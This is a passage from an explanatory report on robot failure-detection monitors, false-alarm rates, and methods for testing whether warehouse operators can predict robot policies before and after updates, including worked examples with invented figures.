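| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA in simulation | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| Liu and colleagues | π0 in simulation | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 |
| Yu and colleagues | Real robot pouring marbles | 98% | 9% |
| Yu and colleagues | Real robot hanging up a mug | 78% | 18% |

The same monitor can do well with one policy and badly with another, as *ReAP* did with π0 and OpenVLA. The consistency check varied even more. When Agia tested it alone on the chair task, it caught 8 of 10 failures with one false alarm, but Liu and colleagues' figures imply that it raised false alarms on about 78% of good runs with π0. Buyers therefore need detection rates for their own robot and tasks. On tasks missing from its training, *ReAP* had a balanced accuracy of only 68%, even though the researchers had set its alarm thresholds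 using runs of those tasks. On tasks included in its training, performed by a real two-armed robot, its balanced accuracy ranged from 71% for folding cloth to 90% for stacking plates.

The *ReAP* alarm gave short warnings, on average about 8% of the run's length before the failure began for OpenVLA and 4.5% for π0. The failed runs lasted 535 steps, so the warnings came roughly 43 and 24 steps ahead. These averages exclude the failures it missed, and they rely on another AI model's estimates of when each failure began. With π0, a rival method called Diff-DAgger gave longer warnings (12%) and caught 99% of failures, but only because it raised an alarm on nearly every run, including about 93% of the successful ones.

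### How many alarms are real

Catching 90% of failures with false alarms on 10% of good runs sounds respectable. Suppose a monitor does this for a robot that fails on 5% of its runs. In 1,000 invented runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run fails | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Run succeeds | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real, or about 32%. In general, if f is the share of runs that fail, c the share of failures caught and a the share of good runs with a false alarm, the share of alarms that are real is

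fc / (fc + (1 − f)a) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

False alarms outnumber real ones because there are 19 times as many successful runs as failures. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only 5 of the 860 runs without one fail (0.6%).

This effect can be hard to see in published tests because they include so many failures. Half of the OpenVLA runs in the *ReAP* test failed, and 75% of the alarms were real. If the monitor kept the same detection rates with a robot that failed on 5% of its runs, only about 13% of its alarms would be real. The same change would lower the share in the π0 test from 94% to 57%.

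Improving the robot also makes each alarm less likely to be real. If an update reduced the invented robot's failures from 5% to 1% and left the monitor's detection rates unchanged, only about 8% of alarms would be real. An operator who had learned to take alarms seriously before the update would then find nearly all of them false.

### One operator and several robots

Suppose the warehouse supervisor's twelve robots each make ten deliveries an hour, with the 5% failure rate and the monitor from the table. The supervisor would get about 17 alarms an hour, or one every three and a half minutes, and 11 would be false. If each alarm takes a minute to check, another would arrive during about a quarter of the checks. The monitor would also miss about five failures in an eight-hour shift.

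Checking every alarm is still worthwhile. A check takes one minute, while a dropped crate costs an hour, so even an alarm with a 2% chance of being real deserves a look. But a person who finds nothing wrong two times out of three may start to ignore alarms. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false ones and miss more failures. The next table compares the two settings over 1,000 runs, assuming that the stricter one catches 60% of failures with false alarms on 1% of good runs, and that a check always prevents the failure:

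| Setting | Supervisor checks | Alarms checked | Crates dropped | Minutes lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | Every alarm | 140 | 5 | 440 |
| Sensitive | Half of the alarms | 70 | 27.5 | 1,720 |
| Strict | Every alarm | 39.5 | 20 | 1,240 |

The sensitive setting is much better than the strict one if the supervisor checks every alarm, but worse if they ignore half of them. The best threshold therefore depends on how people respond to false alarms, which a test on recorded runs cannot measure.

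The assumption that a check always prevents the failure is also generous. If the warning comes only a few dozen steps ahead, the robot could easily fail while the supervisor is dealing with another one. The robot could stop and wait at each alarm, but then every false alarm would interrupt a good delivery. An alarm at the supervisor's desk also doesn't warn a picker standing under the arm.

*ARMADA* comes closest to testing this arrangement on real robots. The robots work without constant supervision, and when FLOAT raises an alarm, the robot's request for help joins a queue. The system assigns the oldest request to an idle operator, who takes over the robot by remote control. The robots later train on recordings of what the operators did.

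Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT's balanced accuracy averaged nearly 95% over four tasks. That average is hard to reconcile with their detailed results for two of the tasks, which were 95% for the marbles and 80% for the mug. Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, the average would be just under 94%.

With *ARMADA*, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 points with Sirius, an earlier method that requires someone to watch the robot all the time. *ARMADA* needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round, so its advantage appeared only as the policy improved. In a separate test, the system collected more than twice as much operator intervention data from three robots folding towels at the same time in different surroundings as it did from one robot in the same working time. The researchers count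 this as a benefit because the recordings are training data, though a warehouse manager would count the time spent intervening as labour.

The results show that an alarm and a queue can replace constant watching in a laboratory. They do not show how operators react to hours of false alarms, or how quickly someone who has not been watching can understand what has gone wrong. When necessary, the system moves the robot back to an earlier position before handing over control, so the operator starts from a simpler situation. Someone still has to reset the scene by hand, for example by picking up spilled marbles, so at least one person has to be near the robots.

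## Testing whether operators can predict the robot, before and after updates

After giving its staff rules, clips, lessons, previews and alarms, a warehouse still has to test whether they can predict the robot. It has to check first whether the summary matches the robot's behaviour, then whether staff can predict the robot in situations they have not seen, and finally whether they make good decisions about deploying it or taking control.

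### Fidelity, prediction, decision

Engineers can check fidelity without operators by running the policy in new situations and counting how often its behaviour matches the explanation, as in the sentence-by-sentence check of a written summary. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, focuses on checks that don't involve people, because tests with people cost more and their conclusions can vary with the testers' skill. That is a good reason to check fidelity first, but tests with operators are still needed.

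Suppose a summary is right in 90% of situations, every question has two possible answers, and a reader applies the summary correctly 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader's predictions will be right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The last term covers cases where the summary is wrong but the reader misapplies it and gets the right answer by accident. Readers can do much worse, as Boggess and colleagues' participants did with the plain version of the sentences.

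People can use common sense to pass a prediction test even when the summary is poor, so the tester needs to know how well they predict without the summary. Zhang and colleagues had each participant predict an agent's next action, read an explanation and then predict the same action again. This compares each person's predictions before and after the explanation, although part of any gain could come from thinking about the question twice.

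An operator who predicts the robot correctly may still make a bad decision. A supervisor may correctly predict that a robot will need two minutes to get round a blocked aisle, and still take control and neglect eleven other robots. A picker may expect the arm to come out but misjudge how far, and walk past anyway. A prediction test is a stand-in for the operator's job, and Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warned against relying on stand-ins for the real task.

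To test a supervisor's decisions, a trainer can pause a recording, ask the supervisor whether to leave the robot alone or take over, and then play the rest, which shows what happens if nobody intervenes. The supervisor loses a few minutes by taking over from a robot that would have succeeded, and an hour by leaving alone one that drops its crate. The supervisor's score is the total time lost.

### Writing the questions

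*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several kinds of question. Questions about the agent's next action are easy to mark, but people can sometimes guess the answer, and one action out of thousands reveals little about a long task. Questions about the agent's goal cover the whole task, but the tester has to train several agents with different goals.

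They also suggest asking what change in the situation would make the agent act differently. This suits the drilling cell, where Policy A responds to the person and Policy B to the warning lamp. Operators could be told that a person is in the cell and the arm has slowed down, then asked whether the arm would speed up if the lamp failed. The answer is no for Policy A and yes for Policy B. An operator who has only learned that the arm slows down for people will give the wrong answer for Policy B.

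For a robot arm, the tester can ask whether any part of it will cross a painted line within three seconds. If the picker has only three seconds in the aisle, a correct answer that takes ten should count as wrong. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) used response time as its main measure and accuracy as its second, because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

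A question that almost everyone gets right, or almost everyone gets wrong, can't show which training works better. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, where 86 people predicted an agent's moves in an enlarged, 36-square version of noughts and crosses. On the four questions, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people picked the right square, and the researchers found no significant differences between the explanations they were testing.

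They then gave partial credit based on how highly the agent had ranked the square the person picked. This distinguishes someone who picks the agent's second choice from someone who picks its thirteenth. But two of the hard questions became too easy, and nearly everyone scored well on them. Only the first question separated people well, and it produced the only significant result.

Partial credit of this kind requires Q-values and, like regret, could reward someone who expects the arm to pass on the wrong side of a person's hand. For an arm, it would be better to define a near miss in centimetres.

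Researchers have good reason to drop questions that everyone gets wrong, but an employer should keep those that concern a hazard. If every picker wrongly expects the arm to stay still, that may be the most useful result of the test.

### Sixteen out of twenty

In an invented test, a picker watches 20 recordings of the warehouse robot with its arm inside a shelf. Each recording pauses, and the picker predicts whether the arm will stay still or swing out. The picker gets 16 right, which sounds good. But the arm stays still in 14 of the recordings, so somebody who knew nothing about the robot and always answered "stays still" would get 14. The picker has gained 2 points out of a possible 6:

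(16 − 14) / (20 − 14) = 2/6 ≈ 33%

Even that figure is very uncertain. With 16 correct answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the picker's true accuracy runs from 56% to 94%. Always giving the most common answer is right 70% of the time, so the picker's true gain over that baseline could be anywhere from well below zero to 81% of the possible improvement. Someone with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would score 16 or more about a quarter of the time.

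With 160 correct answers out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%, but few pickers would sit through 200 recordings. Testing ten pickers on the same 20 recordings also produces 200 answers. These can show whether the training works on average, but not whether a particular picker is ready. The average is also less precise than it would be with 200 unrelated answers, because all ten pickers see the same recordings.

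A perfect score may also be impossible if the robot's behaviour varies. In the earlier invented tests, the arm swung out in 29 of 40 runs with a jammed crate. Even a picker who knows this, and always predicts a swing when a crate jams, will be right only about 73% of the time. In such cases, the formula should use the best achievable score in place of 20.

### The same score with different consequences

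Two pickers can both score 16 and be very different people to have in an aisle:

| | Arm stays still (14 recordings) | Arm swings out (6 recordings) | Total correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picker 1 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Picker 2 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Always "stays still" | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Suppose the arm swings out on one lift in 100, and each picker passes behind the robot during 1,000 lifts, acting on the same kinds of prediction. Picker 1 wastes almost two and a half hours on about 283 unnecessary detours of half a minute each. Picker 2 makes no unnecessary detours, but walks under a moving arm about seven times. Picker 2's predictions are still right 99% of the time, against 72% for Picker 1, so an employer who looked only at accuracy on the job would wrongly choose Picker 2 as the one to copy.

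The tester should therefore score dangerous situations separately, with their own pass mark. The tester should also choose these situations deliberately, because 20 random lifts would probably include no swing, and can take them from near misses or a *RoCUS* search.

Six correct answers out of six are weak evidence. At 95% confidence, Picker 1 could still be missing up to 39% of swings. By the 3/n rule, Picker 1 would have to answer about 60 such questions without a mistake to show that the figure is below 5%.

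A test full of dangerous cases makes them seem common, as selected clips do. An operator who comes to expect a swing may do better in the test than in an aisle where it happens once in 100 lifts. The tester can reduce this effect by including more ordinary recordings.

### Why ratings are no substitute

People rate their understanding of a robot without knowing what they have got wrong, so testing operators' predictions is more reliable than asking whether they understand it, though asking would take much less work.

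Describing accurately how a robot works is harder than giving a rating, but people who can do it may still be poor at predicting what the robot will do. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, studied 124 people who watched an agent control a tank in a simple war game. Before each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack. They then saw its choice. Depending on their group, they also saw heat maps of what had influenced the choice, bar charts of the agent's expected rewards, both, or neither. At the end, they wrote down how they thought the agent made its decisions.

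People with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people with neither. But at three of the 14 decisions, the group with both predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both tried to combine several factors from the maps and charts and predicted wrongly. The bar charts also raised the mental effort people reported, and some participants complained that there was too much to take in.

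The 14 decisions varied widely in difficulty. At least 75% of the people without explanations were right on four of them, while no group did better than guessing on two others. Each kind of explanation helped in some situations, and Anderson and colleagues point out that adding up the results for all 14 would have cancelled these effects out. A warehouse should likewise look at the results for each question before the total.

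*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) also reports the study in which 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man, and includes participants' ratings of the four explanations. Participants' accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found the task or how well they felt they understood the explanation, for any of the four.

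When people saw clips of similar past situations, those who felt more confident were more often right, but when they read a description of the agent's next action, accuracy fell at each higher level of confidence. A manager who put the most confident people in charge would therefore do well with the clips and badly with the description, and could not tell from the confidence ratings alone which case applied.

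Ratings are still useful. In Anderson and colleagues' study, reports of mental effort helped explain why more information sometimes led to worse predictions. Ratings also matter because operators will switch off a display they hate. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to collect ratings alongside tests of what people can do, but warn that ratings can depend on who is answering and how the question is worded.

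### Who takes the test, and when

Most of the people in these studies would never see the agent again. Towers and colleagues recruited participants through a crowdsourcing website and paid them £5 for a survey that typically took 14 minutes. Anderson and colleagues brought people into a laboratory for two hours, but they were university volunteers playing with an unfamiliar game.

Results could be better or worse for trained operators than for these volunteers. An experienced picker may recognise the sound of a jammed crate and predict what happens next without a summary. But the same picker may expect the new robot to behave like the last one, a habit that online volunteers don't have to unlearn. Results from volunteers can reasonably guide which methods to try first, but the warehouse has to test a method on its own staff before anyone relies on it.

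Narayan tested people again on a later day, but few other studies have. A sensible schedule would be a test straight after training, another on the next shift and a third a month later. Each test should use new recordings of the same kinds of situation, because reusing the old ones would test whether people remember the answers. If some people miss the later tests, the report should give their earlier scores separately, in case the people who scored lowest were the ones who stayed away.

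Anderson and colleagues found that no group of participants became more accurate over 14 decisions, even though they learned the right answer after every prediction. This was a single session with a game, so months of working near a robot in an aisle may well teach staff more, but an employer shouldn't assume it.

### When an update makes a correct belief wrong

Suppose the warehouse robot used to back away from a blocked aisle, and an update makes it turn left immediately instead. It now clears blockages faster and completes more deliveries, but supervisors who learned the old behaviour will predict the wrong first movement. They will do so with some confidence, because that prediction had been right for months.

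The success rate can rise, fall or stay the same when the robot's movements change, so a release note that reads "deliveries up 4%" does not help a picker decide where to stand. The staff need to know where the old and new versions act differently.

### Clips of two versions disagreeing

In *I Don't Think So*, Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir select clips for exactly this kind of comparison. They designed the method for choosing between two agents, but it works equally well for two versions of one robot:

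1. Run the old version in a simulator, and in every state also ask the new version what it would do.
2. Where the two choose different actions, let the new version take over for a few steps and record where it ends up.
3. Return to the point of disagreement and continue with the old version.
4. Repeat the whole process with the new version in the lead, because the leader determines which states come up.
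5. Rank the disagreements and show the most important ones as pairs of clips, with both versions on the screen.

The ranking uses the policies' own values. Two separately trained policies may use different scales, so the program first converts each policy's Q-values to a scale from 0 to 1. The value of a state, V, is the sum of both policies' highest scaled Q-values there. The importance of a disagreement is then

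|V(last state on the old version's path) − V(last state on the new version's path)|

Here are two invented disagreements:

| Disagreement | Old version's path | New version's path | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait at the crossing, or drive on | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Pass a picker on the left, or on the right | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 |

Amitai and Amir compare the ends of the paths to filter out disagreements that don't affect the outcome, such as whether a car overtakes on the left or the right, which is their example. This makes sense for someone choosing the better driver. But the picker needs to know which side the robot will pass on, and the formula gives that disagreement an importance of zero. A version of the method for operators should rank disagreements by something they care about, such as how far apart the two arms get.

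Like HIGHLIGHTS, the ranking can miss blind spots, in this case those that both versions of the policy share. The method also needs Q-values and a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Without Q-values, engineers could still record the disagreements and rank them by distance, but for a robot arm they would have to decide how different two movements must be to count as a disagreement.

In the first of two experiments, 74 people watched clips of agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The three agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. One group saw disagreement clips, which show what two agents would do from the same position, and the other saw separate HIGHLIGHTS clips of each agent. The disagreement group picked the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs. The HIGHLIGHTS group did badly partly because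 one clip showed the best agent hopping back and forth between logs, which made it look indecisive.

The second experiment is closer to an operator's needs, but its results are weaker. Forty-five people watched cars on a simulated highway and judged which of two cars prioritised, for example, keeping its distance more. Disagreement clips worked significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for one pair of cars but not for the other. Much of the advantage for that pair came from chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Neither experiment tested whether people could predict what an agent would do next.

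Neither confidence nor satisfaction differed significantly between the two kinds of clips in either experiment. The people who more often picked the better Frogger agent were no more confident in their choice.

### Whether people notice a harmful update

Updates do not always improve a policy, and Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell when they do. They recruited 308 people online and analysed data from 280. Each participant watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava tiles, and corrected the moves they disagreed with. A program then replaced the agent's policy with whichever of several ready-made alternatives best matched the corrections. The participant compared the old and new policies, and accepted or rejected the update. Each participant did this five times.

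The researchers warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse. The four groups differed in what they saw after each one:

- 69 people got only a written notice, and the program adopted every update automatically.
- 62 saw both policies on the grid where they had just made their corrections.
- 76 saw both policies on a randomly chosen grid.
- 73 saw both policies on the grid where their scores differed most.

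In the first group, 65% of updates raised the agent's average score over a fixed set of 18 grids. Someone who accepted every update would therefore have been right about two-thirds of the time.

People who saw the largest difference judged the updates most accurately over the 18 grids. Seeing the familiar grid was better for judging the agent on that grid alone. The gap between these two groups was widest for harmful updates:

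| What people saw | Good updates, correct for the familiar grid | Harmful updates, correct over all 18 grids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The familiar grid | 89.8% | 42.0% |
| The grid with the largest difference | 77.7% | 72.7% |

With the familiar grid, people accepted 58% of the harmful updates, more than the 50% expected by chance. With the better display, they still accepted more than a quarter. A supplier who demonstrates an update on the customer's usual task is doing the equivalent of showing the familiar grid, though probably in good faith.

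At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a final round. Their bonus depended on the score, so this was a real decision about reliance. In the group that saw the largest differences, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who chose to play themselves. The other groups showed no such pattern.

Satisfaction ratings alone would not have revealed most of this. The three groups that saw demonstrations gave them average satisfaction ratings of 4.98 (familiar grid), 4.90 (largest difference) and 4.61 (random grid), which did not differ significantly. People who saw the familiar grid were significantly more likely to say that it helped them see how their corrections had changed the agent. They were right about that, but they were also the group that accepted most of the harmful updates.

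The display relies on the true scoring rule, which limits its use outside the laboratory. The program used this rule to find the grid with the largest difference, but it could instead have calculated which policy was better on average and told people. The clips would be more valuable where nobody can write down a complete scoring rule, but the program would then need another way to choose them. Participants were also asked only to judge whether the new policy was better, and someone who can reject a bad update may still be unable to predict what a good one will do at the next crossing.

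### Policies that change during a shift

Both studies assume that an update is an occasional event with a before and an after. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 two-armed robots that shared one VLA and kept improving it while they worked. The robots sent their attempts to a central computer, which trained the VLA further, guided partly by people's success and failure labels, and sent new versions back. In one run, the 96 robots completed 9,834 attempts between 10:37 and 18:30. Robots could be running different versions at the same time.

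Success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, which cut failures from 25 to 2 in 120 trials. The trials used two robots that had not supplied any training data.

The training method repeats successful movements from situations that resemble recent failures. If it works as intended, the robot's behaviour should change most where it used to fail, which is also where experienced operators have learned to step in. An operator who used to reach for the charger whenever the robot fumbled it could now reach into the path of an arm that is handling it correctly. This is a guess, because the published results give success rates but do not describe how the movements changed.

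When only eight robots contributed experience, more training made the policy worse than its starting point on two of the five tasks, packing phones and assembling stools. An operator who assumed that robots always improve with experience would have been wrong about both tasks.

The system attaches a version number to the actions it sends to each robot. Each robot could display that number, so that a supervisor could see whether the robot in aisle 7 is running the version the staff trained on. This would be cheap, and it would at least prevent people from applying what they know about one version to a robot running another.

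### When to retest

A workable rule is to retest operators when the correct answer to one of their test questions changes. Retesting everyone after every update would be impossible with a system like this, and retesting once a year would be far too late.

To apply it, engineers keep a fixed library of situations for each question on the operators' list, with extra copies of the dangerous ones. Before a release, they run the new version in all of them and compare what an observer would see. The results for the warehouse robot might look like this, again with invented numbers and 40 runs per version:

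| What the robot does | Old version | New version | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swings its arm out when a crate jams | 29 | 12 | Tell the pickers; include it in the next routine test |
| Swings its arm out when a crate slides out freely | 0 | 7 | Hold the release; if it goes ahead, retrain and retest the pickers first |
| Turns left first at a blocked aisle | 3 | 35 | Retest the supervisors before release |
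| Drops a crate wrapped in film | 6 | 5 | No retest |

In the first row, the pickers' old belief has become too cautious. They will keep making detours that are often unnecessary but safe, so the retest can wait. The old belief in the second row is now dangerous, and the change from 0 to 7 in 40 runs is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). Because the risk is a head injury, even weaker evidence should be enough to stop the release.

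Each new version should be compared with the version on which the operators last passed, even if there have been several since. If each of ten updates changes the robot's behaviour in 1% of situations, no single update seems to justify a retest, but together they could change almost 10%. A routine test every few months is still necessary, because people forget and because the library contains only the situations that somebody thought of. A near miss that surprises an experienced operator should trigger a retest on that question straight away, whatever the comparison showed.

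Nobody can compare versions of a continuously learning robot if they change during the shift. The warehouse could therefore let the robots collect experience all day but release a new version to the aisles only once a month, after the comparison and any retests. This would slow the learning. In a test with 16 robots, *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 86.7% success when the robots got a new version every 500 training steps and 80.0% when they got one every 1,500. Success was lowest, at 75.0%, with updates every 100 steps, so more frequent updates don't always improve the robots' performance. A few robots in a fenced area could run the newest version and do most of the learning, while the ones that work among people stay on the version their operators can predict.
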